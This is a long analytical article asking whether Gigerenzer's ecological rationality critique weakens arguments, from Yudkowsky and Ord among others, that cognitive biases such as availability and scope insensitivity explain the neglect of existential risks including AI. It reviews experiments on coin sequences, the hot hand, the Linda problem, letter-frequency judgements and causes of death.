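# Do ecological rationality critiques undermine bias-based arguments about the neglect of existential risk?

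## The argument that cognitive biases hide existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who study these risks think humanity neglects them, responding less than their size warrants. Some attribute this neglect to cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people judge probabilities and weigh large numbers. If they are right, the public's lack of alarm is poor evidence that the danger is small. A rival school in psychology, ecological rationality, holds that much of what other psychologists call bias is sound habit in the settings where people normally make judgements. Whether this criticism weakens the argument depends on exactly what the argument is, and its proponents rarely set it out step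 by step.

### Basic concepts

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of bad future they lock humanity into: extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form nobody can undo. Such events allow no second chances, so they require what Ord calls "foresight rather than trial and error". People learn about most hazards by experiencing them or hearing from someone who has, but nobody can learn about extinction that way.

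A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that uses only part of the available information. For example, someone might judge how dangerous a road is by the crashes they remember there instead of looking up the full accident record. A cognitive bias is a systematic gap between people's judgements and a true value or an accepted norm. Systematic errors lean the same way in most people, so averaging many people's judgements does not cancel them out.

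The norm is the standard against which a judgement counts as right or wrong. The entry *Bounded Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic as an example. A psychologist who describes how people add has to presuppose a standard of correct addition, which the axioms of arithmetic supply, though no teacher would use those axioms to help a child get better at sums. With risk, the norm is sometimes a fact, such as how many people died of diabetes last year, and sometimes a disputable principle, such as that preventing ten times as many deaths is worth ten times as much. For an event that has never happened, there is no count to check a judgement against.

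In this literature, an environment is the structure of the situations in which people use a heuristic, including how often events occur, what feedback follows and how serious errors are. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wanted a theory of choice that suits the limited information and computing power of real organisms "in the kinds of environments in which such organisms exist". The same rule can work well in one environment and badly in another. For example, most people follow a rule of not letting others take advantage of them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule works most of the time but works badly in the ultimatum game. In this laboratory game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, both get nothing. People often turn down offers of 30 percent or less, so they end up with less money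 than they could have had.

### Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter

The classic statement of the bias argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, published in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His draft dates from August 2006, when nearly everyone saw advanced AI as a distant prospect. The chapter draws on the heuristics-and-biases programme of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which studies heuristics through the errors they produce. It covers nine biases, the last of them from social psychology.

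| Bias | Pattern in the experiments | Application to global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People judge events frequent when examples come to mind easily | Nobody remembers an extinction, so it seems less likely |
| Hindsight bias | People who know an outcome think it was predictable | The past looks tame, so people expect few surprises |
| Conjunction fallacy | Added detail makes a story seem more likely, though it can only make it less so | Detailed threats and detailed reassurances both convince too easily |
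| Confirmation bias | People test unwelcome claims harder than welcome ones | People search for reasons why humanity will survive |
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number or image pulls later estimates towards it | Films and novels stand in for evidence |
| Affect heuristic | One good or bad feeling shapes views of both risk and benefit | A technology that promises a lot seems safe |
| Scope insensitivity | Valuations barely rise with the number affected | A tenfold rise in deaths hardly moves people |
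| Overconfidence | Confident estimates fail far more often than they should | Expert assurances of "a million to one" deserve less trust |
| Bystander effect | People in groups respond less to emergencies | Everyone waits for somebody else to look alarmed |

Availability and scope insensitivity (the chapter's term is scope neglect) are the two biases that matter most for what follows. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *N* the number of people it would kill, the expected death toll is *p* × *N*. Availability affects how large people think *p* is, while scope insensitivity affects how much they care about *N*, so the two can compound. Someone who puts *p* at a tenth of its true value, and to whom a billion deaths feel hardly worse than a million, has two separate reasons to dismiss the risk, and correcting one bias would leave the other in place.

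In both cases, Yudkowsky moves from laboratory findings to extinction in a few steps. On availability, he starts with a puzzle about whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter, then discusses a study of how people estimate causes of death before turning to research on floods. The geographer Robert Kates had reported in 1962 that people who live with floods seem to treat the worst recent one as the upper limit on what can happen. Ian Burton and colleagues later found that dams and levees made floods rarer but apparently also made people careless, so that each flood did much more damage and the average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky generalises from this that people do not extrapolate from small hazards to large ones. In a single, hedged sentence, he then says that people "may tend" to underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

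The availability heuristic can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a rare event, depending on whether memory or the news supplies examples. In the causes-of-death study, people overestimated rare causes, and their errors tracked newspaper coverage. Residents of the flood plain, however, underestimated the risk of a rare flood because they had never seen one. People's use of the heuristic therefore does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction. To conclude that they underestimate it, Yudkowsky must also claim that extinction is more like a flood nobody remembers than a murder on the front page.

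Yudkowsky supports his claim about scope insensitivity with a finding that people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, and with studies of human lives. He argues that when a prospective death toll grows from ten million to a hundred million, we do not become ten times as determined to prevent it. The increase only "adds one more zero on paper". In his view, the stakes of extinction also include everyone who might live in the future, so our concern falls even further short of the stakes.

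None of these experiments was about extinction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that there was not yet an experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, and he thought there should be. He offers some support for applying the findings to extinction anyway. Paying people to get the answer right does not usually make biases go away, and he mentions one study in China that offered subjects the equivalent of three months' salary. He argues that people err because they do not know how to do better, so telling them that humanity's survival is at stake would not help.

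But he also observes that talk of extinction seems to put people into a different frame of mind, so that someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. He calls this anecdotal. If it is true, it is a problem for the argument, because findings about birds and floods may then be a poor guide to how people think about extinction.

AI itself comes up only a few times. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical precedents. He also uses himself as an example of the affect heuristic. He expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and at first it gave him no anxiety. His worries reversed only after he had worked through the problems in detail. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, but it illustrates how hopes for a technology could reduce fears about it, through a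 mechanism that doesn't depend on availability or scope insensitivity.

Near the end, Yudkowsky responds to people who ask why, if some existential risk is real, so few people are doing anything about it. The biases he lists are meant as possible answers. The most pointed comes from the bystander experiments of Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room from under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. With three subjects in the room, somebody reported it only 38% of the time, and a subject who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. Each person treated the others' calm as information, though the others knew no more than they did. This finding bears more directly on how much public calm counts as evidence than either of the two more famous biases, because it concerns what people infer from one another's inaction.

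### Ord and the restatements about AI

Ord accepts the same psychology but gives it a smaller role in explaining the neglect, which he measures mainly by money. Humanity spends less on preventing existential catastrophe than on ice cream, and the body that supports the international ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, compared with $2.8 million for an average McDonald's restaurant. Several of his explanations don't involve bias. Protection against existential risk is a global public good, so every country has an incentive to wait for another to pay for it; political decision-making is short-term; and most of the risks are newer than the institutions that would have to deal with them. He also cites availability and scope insensitivity. For example, he says we think of any nuclear war as an utter disaster, and so fail to distinguish a war between states with a handful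 of weapons from one with thousands, which would kill perhaps a thousand times as many people.

Of the two biases, Ord's account relies more on availability. If astronomers saw a large asteroid heading for Earth, hardly anyone would argue against trying to deflect it, which suggests that people care enough about extinction but do not believe it is likely. Ord made a similar point in a talk that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, summarised in *Risky Business*: "No one can imagine such a world-changing event happening on their watch." He also saw a new willingness to act after COVID-19, as one would expect if a recent example makes a whole class of disasters easier to imagine.

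The history in *The Precipice* complicates this. During the Cold War, elites and ordinary people alike worried greatly about nuclear war, although no one had lived through a full nuclear exchange. Lack of precedent therefore does not by itself keep people calm. Hiroshima may have been precedent enough, in which case the question for AI is what would count as a close enough example, and whether people have already seen one.

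Writers on AI risk still use the argument. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, reports that most people first meet the idea of extinction by AI with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear comes only after long thought. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power that gives the world cheap, abundant energy but carries a 10% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next 50 years. He thinks most of us would hold off. Yet Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and AI development continues at great speed. Wiggins explains the difference by the affect heuristic, our tendency to respond to risks that are vivid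 and stir emotion.

The comparison is imperfect because the 10% risk is a given in the nuclear story, whereas Hubinger's 10% is one researcher's opinion, which people are free to disbelieve. A person who rejects the estimate and stays calm may be mistaken about AI without having any bias in how risks feel. Wiggins leaves aside whether the estimates are reasonable, so he cannot rule out that people are calm because they disbelieve them.

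*Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* makes another version of the argument. It was written in 2018 as part of an early draft of a research agenda on AI safety, but the author removed it at the request of a prospective co-author and published it later. Many bias experiments had failed to reproduce by then, so the author picked ones that had held up and seemed plainly relevant to AI, including scope insensitivity and the illusion of control. This was a more careful start than Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which assured readers that the results were robust. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* also considers the possibility that people overestimate a technology's risks, which would deprive humanity of its benefits. The author saw no sign that such fears were holding AI back, perhaps because AI researchers were well funded and optimistic. That observation about one profession at one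 time does not measure whether the biases lead people to underestimate or overestimate risk.

### Five premises and three conclusions

Together, these writings suggest an argument with five premises. The last follows from the others and serves as a reply to anyone reassured by the public's lack of alarm.

1. People respond to existential risk less than its size warrants.
2. Experiments show availability effects and scope insensitivity.
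3. These tendencies operate on judgements about AI risk.
4. Their net effect there is to lower concern.
5. Therefore weak public concern is no sign that the risk is small.

Someone can know premise 1, that people respond too little to the risk, only if they already know roughly how large the risk is, and then they have no need to consult public opinion about it. A sceptic about AI risk will not grant premise 1. For someone undecided, premises 2 to 4 must support premise 5 without it, so the argument depends entirely on the psychology.

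Premise 2 combines the claim that people behave in a certain way in experiments with the claim that this behaviour is a mistake. An experiment can establish the first without settling the second, which depends on the norm used to judge the behaviour. Premise 3 is an extrapolation, as Yudkowsky conceded of his own case. People form their views of AI from news, films and what they have seen the technology do, which is very different from answering a questionnaire about oil ponds.

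Proponents give Premise 4 the least attention, and it may be the hardest to establish. Availability can raise concern as well as lower it, and people can recall plenty of robot uprisings from popular culture. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk, lists six who hold that people do not viscerally grasp the danger and that the absence of a past catastrophe breeds complacency. Two others hold that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught the public to fear something for which there is no rational case. Both groups rely on the idea that what people can easily picture distorts what they believe, but they reach opposite diagnoses.

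People who accept every premise may still draw conclusions of quite different strength. The weakest is that bias explains the neglect. This conclusion assumes that the risk is large and explains only why people do not react to it. Wiggins attempts no more than this. It would matter to a campaigner deciding how to talk about AI, but it gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind.

A stronger conclusion is that, because of bias, the public's lack of concern is not evidence that the risk is low. Philosophers call this debunking, which means showing that a belief arose in a way that does not track the truth, so the fact that people hold it is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose someone reads the technical arguments and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then cuts it to 2% because few people are worried. A successful debunking puts them back at 5%. This conclusion is premise 5,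 and Yudkowsky needs it when people ask him why nobody is acting.

The strongest conclusion is that bias is a reason to raise one's estimate, in this example above 5%. The five premises don't justify that. A further argument would have to show that 5% was too low, for instance because whoever estimated it shares everyone else's blind spot. Yudkowsky comes close when he suggests that people tend to underestimate the risk of extinction, though he also warns against substituting accusations of bias for facts about the hazard.

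Researchers on ecological rationality, most prominently the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that a judgement that departs from the norm is not necessarily a mistake. They hold that the test of a heuristic is how well it serves a goal in the environment where people use it, and that a rule that ignores some information can predict better there than one that uses all of it.

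## The ecological rationality critique

Herbert Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment in which it works as the other. He thought that nobody could judge a way of thinking without looking at where people use it, just as nobody can tell how well scissors cut by examining a single blade. On this view, showing that people ignore half of the available information isn't enough to judge their reasoning, because it describes only the mind and not the environment.

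### From Simon to Gigerenzer

Gigerenzer's *The rationality wars* (2024) gives a history of the research programme that grew from this idea. He acknowledges that he took a side in the dispute. By his account, psychologists thought fairly well of human reasoning until about 1970. In 1967, Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles and concluded that statistical theory was a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman published an article that reached roughly the opposite conclusion. By 2020, Peterson and Beach's article had 479 citations and Tversky and Kahneman's had more than 15,000.

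The experiments had changed too. As a doctoral student, Tversky gave 24 people 1,000 trials each to learn the odds of a device that produced random outcomes. With Kahneman, he switched to written problems that took a few minutes and gave people no chance to learn. In *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), who sympathise with the critique, also trace much of the pessimism about human judgement to this change of method. If they are right, the two bodies of research partly measured different abilities.

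Simon's followers also disputed what counts as rational. The usual norm is expected utility theory, on which a rational person weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its axioms, thought it applied only in "small worlds" such as roulette, where a person knows every possible future state and every consequence of each action. Gigerenzer holds that most important decisions take place in large worlds, where nobody can list everything that might happen. He retells a story from the philosopher John Searle, who tried to talk a Pentagon official out of bombing North Vietnam. The official drew two curves on a blackboard and said the enemy would have to give up at the point where the curves crossed, assuming only that they were rational, but the North Vietnamese fought on until the Americans left.

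Researchers in this programme raise four objections to the work on biases, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### A norm that does not fit the situation

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most so-called errors of reasoning do not violate probability theory. The clearest example is the work of the psychologists Hahn and Warren, which Gigerenzer (2018) uses in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* to dispute the claim that people misunderstand chance.

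Most people think someone tossing a fair coin is more likely to get the string HHT (heads, heads, tails) than HHH. Kahneman and Tversky called this a mistake, because three tosses produce each string with probability 1/8. They thought people expected even a tiny sample to show the equal balance of heads and tails that appears in the long run.

Now suppose someone tosses the coin four times. There are 16 equally likely sequences. HHT appears in four of them (HHTH, HHTT, HHHT and THHT), and HHH appears in only three (HHHH, HHHT and THHH). The chance of seeing HHT is therefore 4/16 and the chance of seeing HHH is 3/16, so the popular intuition is correct. Each string occurs four times in total across the 16 sequences, but two of the occurrences of HHH overlap inside HHHH. HHT cannot overlap with itself, so its occurrences are spread over more sequences.

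The advantage can be large. On average a person waits eight tosses for the first HHT and 14 for the first HHH. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75%, compared with about 50% for HHHH.

The intuition is correct only when *k* < *n* < ∞, where *k* is the length of the string and *n* is the number of tosses a person watches. When *k* = *n*, the two strings are equally likely, and anyone who thinks HHT is more likely is wrong. A gambler who has seen three heads and thinks tails is due makes this mistake by comparing HHHT with HHHH over exactly four tosses, which Gigerenzer calls a true fallacy. He argues that *k* < *n* is the usual situation in life, since people have generally watched more tosses than the few they are asked about. The analysis explains why a sensible person might answer HHT when an experimenter asks about exactly three tosses, although that answer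 is still wrong.

Professional researchers overlooked the same property of short sequences. In 1985 Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 basketball players at Cornell University take 100 shots each. They found that, for all but one player, hits were no more common than misses after three hits in a row, and concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo later showed that the comparison was wrong. If a player who hits half of all shots takes four, six of the 16 possible sequences include a shot that follows two hits in a row. The share of such shots that go in averages about 0.42 across those six sequences, although no shot depends on any other. A player who still scores 50% after a streak is therefore doing better than chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo reanalysed the original data with this correction, they found that a streak raised performance by about 11 percentage points.

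A norm can also fail to fit because the subject interprets the question differently from the experimenter. Yudkowsky's list includes the conjunction fallacy. The standard demonstration describes Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people call it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true if "probable" has its mathematical meaning. Gigerenzer points out that in ordinary English the word can also mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". When experimenters ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists, most of the errors disappear.

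Another famous problem concerns a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 for certain to a gamble that might save everyone. When the experimenter says instead that 400 will die under the certain programme, most prefer the gamble. Each description of the certain programme gives only the number saved or only the number who die, while the description of the gamble covers both. When several research groups added the missing number ("and 400 people will not be saved"), the difference disappeared. Some subjects had apparently taken "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200.

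These cases weaken premise 2 of the bias argument (that experiments show people making mistakes), but only for some biases. The objection is strongest when the norm is open to dispute or the question is ambiguous. Someone who estimates that a disease kills 500 people a year when it kills 50,000 has made an error by any standard.

### Random error that resembles bias

Gigerenzer uses the term "bias bias" for a tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error, or no verifiable error. The mistake often comes from overlooking regression toward the mean. In the 1880s Francis Galton noticed that the sons of tall fathers were on average shorter than their fathers, and that the fathers of tall sons were on average shorter than their sons. Neither pattern meant that heights were changing between generations. When two quantities are imperfectly related, cases picked for being extreme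 on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

Research on overconfidence shows how this can mislead. In a typical study, people answer general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer. When they report 100% confidence, they are right about 90% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. But when researchers start instead with the questions that everybody got right, average confidence is about 90%, which looks like underconfidence. The same people cannot be both, and the reanalyses that Gigerenzer cites attribute most or all of the original pattern to noise in the ratings. He explains the results of the causes-of-death study that Yudkowsky relied on in the same way.

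Researchers also created overconfidence by choosing trick questions. Asked whether New York or Rome is further south, most people reason from climate and wrongly say Rome, although climate is a good guide to latitude for most pairs of cities. In such studies, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 10 percentage points. An analysis of 130 studies found that the gap almost vanished when researchers drew the questions at random from a defined set, such as all the large cities in a region.

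If the public's errors about AI were random, they would largely cancel out, the average view would be fairly informative, and the attempt to debunk public calm would fail. But Galton's reversal test can't show whether these errors are random, because it requires many cases with known true values, and whether AI poses an existential risk is a single question whose answer is unknown.

### Whether the biases cost anything

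A tendency that breaks a rule of logic might still do no harm. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig investigate whether people who break such rules end up poorer, sicker or worse informed. They distinguish coherence, meaning that a person's judgements fit one another, from correspondence, meaning that the judgements fit the world. A government that puts the chance that HIV does not cause AIDS at 99%, and the chance that it does at 1%, is coherent. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 99.9%, and the chance that it doesn't at 1%, is incoherent because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but would have made far better decisions about treatment.

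The best-known argument that incoherence is costly is the "money pump". A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will supposedly keep paying a little to swap one for another, losing money forever. The researchers searched the literature for cases of this, and did the same for other rules of coherence.

| Rule people are supposed to follow | Articles | Evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity: preferences should not run in circles | 107 | Nobody became a money pump |
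| Procedural invariance: choosing between options and pricing them should give the same ranking | 1,036 | Four studies tested for costs, and trading sharply reduced the reversals or the losses |
| Independence: a new third option should not reverse a preference between two others | 200 | None |
| Descriptive invariance: rewording should not change a choice | Hundreds | Only indirect signs, in some negotiation exercises that counted towards course grades |

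Arkes and colleagues also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for counterexamples. The replies named ten studies, only one of which the team thought deserved a closer look. In it, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rule in the Linda problem. An older experiment had found the same with real payoffs.

This mainly shows that almost nobody had looked for costs. Arkes and colleagues say that a lack of evidence of costs is not evidence that there are none, and suggest that many researchers thought the costs too obvious to test. Later summaries are less careful. Gigerenzer writes that in more than 1,000 studies of preference reversals, trading or financial feedback made the reversals and their costs largely disappear. But more than 1,000 is the number of articles searched, and only four of them tested for costs.

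The review also has little to do with the biases that matter most for existential risk. It covered rules of consistency, and its search topics included neither availability nor scope insensitivity. Even its best evidence depends on people losing money, learning from the loss, and playing again. In one of the four experiments, a third of choices were reversals at first. The rate halved after three rounds in which somebody exploited the inconsistency, and it fell below 5% after nine.

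Teaching can also help people reason better. Suppose that 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Most people cannot work out the chance that someone who tests positive is ill. The problem is easier when stated as counts. Out of 100 people, ten are ill and nine of them test positive, as do nine of the 90 healthy people. Nine of the 18 people who test positive are ill, so the chance is one half. Gigerenzer reports that a two-hour course in this method raised students' correct answers from 10% to 90%, and that they still scored 90% three months later. Yudkowsky had argued that people err because they do not know how to do better. These results support him, but they also suggest that some biases are much easier to correct than the comparison with optical illusions implies.

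### Simple rules and scarce data

The fourth objection is the most technical. It holds that a rule can be biased and still predict better than an unbiased one. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, bases it on a standard result in statistics, which breaks up a method's average squared error:

*expected error = bias² + variance + noise*

Here bias is the distance between the truth and the method's average prediction over many possible samples of data. Variance is how widely its predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

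Suppose a café sells 100 lunches on an average Saturday, and its owner wants to estimate that average from a few weeks of records. She could use an elaborate formula that accounts for weather, season and local events. Its estimates would depend heavily on which weeks she had recorded, so three different sets of records might give 80, 100 and 120. These average 100, so the bias is zero, but the variance is (20² + 0² + 20²)/3, or about 267. A crude rule might give 88, 90 and 92 from the same records. These average 90, which is ten too low, so the squared bias is 100, but the variance is only about 3. Although the crude rule's estimates are always too low, its expected squared error is about 103, compared with 267 for the formula. If she wants to forecast one particular Saturday, random variation in that day's sales adds the same amount to both totals.

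With several years of records, the elaborate formula might give 98, 100 and 102. Its error would fall to about 3, while the crude rule would still be ten lunches too low. The better method depends on how much data the owner has.

Brighton finds the same reversal in a real case. A burglar in Baltimore County, Maryland, committed 15 burglaries from one home, and the task is to predict where he lived from the places he burgled. One method takes the average position of the burglaries. The other calculates a probability for every part of the map, assuming that offenders are less likely to strike further from home. The second method is almost exactly right when given all 15 burglaries, while the average position is about 1.5 kilometres off, but the average position is more accurate when there are fewer than nine.

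Psychologists have found similar results for rules that people may actually use. Someone using the take-the-best rule to judge which of two cities is larger checks the clues in order of reliability and decides on the first one that differs between the cities. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos list conditions under which rules like this do no worse than a formula that adds up all the clues. One condition is that each clue outweighs all the weaker ones combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so later clues can never overturn an earlier one. Şimşek found that such conditions were very common in 51 real datasets. In the median dataset, a rule that stopped at the first useful clue did as well as multiple regression in about 90% of cases.

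Brighton calls a rule biased when its predictions are off on average. Yudkowsky means this too when he says that people are biased about extinction, but he also implies that they would judge better without the bias. The formula shows that this does not follow, since removing a bias can add more error through variance than it removes. But the formula does not show that any particular biased rule is accurate. Brighton knew the burglar's address, and the creators of the 51 datasets knew the answers. Without known answers to score the rules against, we cannot tell whether a simple rule has low error.

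### Replies from the other camp

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in *On the reality of cognitive illusions* (1996). By Gigerenzer's account, they defended their norms and accused him of "normative agnosticism", a refusal to let any single standard settle what counts as an error. He had also complained that they never defined heuristics such as availability precisely enough to test. They replied that the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see patterns, had never fully specified their principles either, and that it would be unwise to insist on exact models of mental processes as the main way forward.

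Kahneman and Tversky also took Gigerenzer to claim that every cognitive illusion disappears when people think in frequencies. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied this and said he had tested models that predict when frequency judgements are and aren't valid. Kahneman and Tversky were partly right about the facts. Hertwig, who co-wrote the review of costs, later ran experiments with Mellers and Kahneman in which the error in the Linda problem sometimes survived the change to frequencies.

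Their defence of loose definitions is weaker, and this matters for existential risk. A loosely defined heuristic can explain almost any result after the fact, so availability can account for both calm about extinction and fear of robots. To be useful here, a theory of availability would have to predict which of these a survey will find before anyone runs it.

The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, who named the "rationality wars" in 2002, doubted that the two camps disagreed about much. According to Gigerenzer, they took the question to be how often people depart from the rules of logic and probability, with one side emphasizing the failures and the other the successes. He objects that the camps also disagree about what good reasoning is. He seems right about the coin and Linda problems, where the dispute is over which question the subject should be answering. But the philosophers' diagnosis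 fits much of the rest of the debate. Tversky and Kahneman accepted from the start that heuristics usually work well, and Gigerenzer accepts that they sometimes fail. The two camps could agree about whether a given heuristic works in a given place and differ only in emphasis.

Some defenders of heuristics argue that evolution shaped the mind for problems our ancestors faced, and that we should not blame it for failing elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the gambler's fallacy is rarely a fallacy in a world without casinos, since after five days of rain a sunny spell may be due. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) reply in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* that it is still a fallacy in a world with casinos. They say such defences make a "locus shift" by crediting a person with the good sense of the process that produced the person's habits. Even if a habit is not at fault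 for failing outside the conditions it evolved for, we can blame a person who relies on it there and ought to know better.

They accept the other kind of ecological defence, in which subjects lacked the information to see what the experimenter was asking, and give the Linda problem as one example. They also note that people can be very cautious without holding a false belief. People fasten their seatbelts without expecting a crash, because a crash would be terrible. Similarly, a person can support precautions against an AI catastrophe while thinking it unlikely.

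Boudry and colleagues listed belief in the hot hand among the genuine fallacies, citing statistics that Miller and Sanjurjo have since shown to be mistaken. This error does not undermine their main argument. If people's habits of judgement suited a world of local and repeated dangers, that would explain a failure to take extinction seriously, but it would not make the failure reasonable.

### What the critique commits its holders to

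Claims of ecological rationality are always conditional. The intuition about coins is right when *k* < *n*, and the average position of the crimes is the better guide when there are few burglaries. To defend a heuristic this way, one has to name the heuristic, the goal it serves and the environment, and then show that it does well there. Gigerenzer applies the same test to the methods he criticises. He thinks Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, works well in stable worlds where the past is a reliable guide. In a world of sudden change, it can lead to the "turkey illusion", in which a turkey grows more confident that it is safe each day the farmer feeds it, until the farmer kills it. The critique therefore does not by itself justify feeling safe because nothing terrible has happened yet.

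Gigerenzer holds that where nobody can list the possible outcomes, no meaningful probabilities exist, not even subjective ones. If advanced AI creates such a situation, the expected death toll *p* × *N* has no definite value, so nobody can measure neglect by comparing the public's concern with it. The same argument rules out a sceptic's estimate that the risk is one in a million. Many people who study existential risk would reject so strict a view and argue that a rough probability is better than none.

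None of the critics discussed here applies these arguments to existential risk. Gigerenzer comes closest when he complains about writers who blamed biases for misjudgements of nuclear reactor safety and American security policy. One of these writers criticised Ronald Reagan for relying on the availability heuristic instead of calculating how far the Soviet Union would expand. Gigerenzer objects that the writers on security policy ignored the research that casts doubt on the biases, but he does not try to show that Reagan judged the Soviet Union correctly. Applying the critique to human extinction is therefore a reconstruction. It has to consider each bias separately, because an objection that succeeds against the Linda problem may not apply to an inability to imagine an unprecedented disaster.

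## Availability and the examples that come to mind

Premise 4, the claim that people's habits of judgement lower their concern about AI, relies heavily on the availability heuristic. Suppose a man wants to know how common heart attacks are among people his age. He has no statistics, so he thinks of people he knows who have had one. If several names come to mind quickly, he concludes that heart attacks are common. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge many frequencies and probabilities this way. They expected the method to work fairly well, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but noted that other things also affect recall.

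To judge how often something happens, the man searches his memory and bases his estimate on his impression of how much he finds. Psychologists have interpreted this impression as either a count of the cases he recalls or a sense that cases would come easily, which he can have without listing any. The original theory allowed for both.

Someone who estimates the risk of heart attack by recalling cases among his friends can go wrong even if his memory is perfect. If most of his friends are elderly, he will know of an unusually large number of heart attacks. Or he may have known of a typical number but remember only the dramatic ones. Films about killer robots would mislead people in the first way, by giving them unrepresentative examples to remember.

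### The letter study

Yudkowsky's puzzle about the letter R comes from the 1973 paper. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words with three or more letters. All five are more common in third place. Yet 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it easier to think of words by their first letter, but they did not measure how easily anyone thought of the words.

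Their choice of letters was unusual because all five are more common in third place than in first, whereas 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place. Someone who knew only the general pattern could sensibly answer "first" for all five letters and be wrong every time.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, could find only one published attempt to repeat this experiment, a one-page article by Peter White. White kept the five original consonants and added five that are more common in first position. People correctly judged all five new letters and three of the original ones, N, R and V. R, the letter in Yudkowsky's puzzle, therefore no longer produced the error. Some bias towards first position may have remained, because answers for K, L, R and V still favoured it more than the true frequencies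 justified.

Sedlmeier and his co-authors then ran their own experiments in German, asking whether each of 13 letters was more common in first or second place. They first measured availability by giving 131 students ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in a given position. For every letter, the typical student found at least as many words that began with it as words that had it in second place. If people judged frequency by what they could recall, they should have said that no letter was more common in second place.

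Instead, across three studies with 581 other students, estimates followed the real order of the letters, from C, which is in first place only about 10% of the time, to G, which is there about 99% of the time. The estimates were too close to 50% but usually on the correct side of it. Some students spent 90 seconds per letter listing words before giving any estimates, which should have encouraged them to rely on recall. Their answers moved slightly towards first place and kept the same order.

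These experiments show how the selection of letters can create the appearance of a bias, though they don't show what went wrong in 1973, because they differ from the original in language and letter position. Students overestimated how often C, R, N and L, which are more common in second place, appear in first place. They underestimated this for letters such as G and F, which are more common in first place. A researcher who tested only C, R, N and L would have reported a bias towards first place.

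### Forty-one causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is more relevant to risk. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared pairs of causes of death and chose the more common. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents together, but only 20% of the students chose stroke. Even when people chose correctly, they could misjudge the size of the difference badly. Car accidents killed about 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average answer was 356 times.

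In another experiment, students estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The often-cited results come from the 39 students in this group whose answers the researchers kept. The table shows some of their estimates, averaged to limit the influence of extreme answers, alongside the number of deaths from each cause that a local newspaper reported.

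| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

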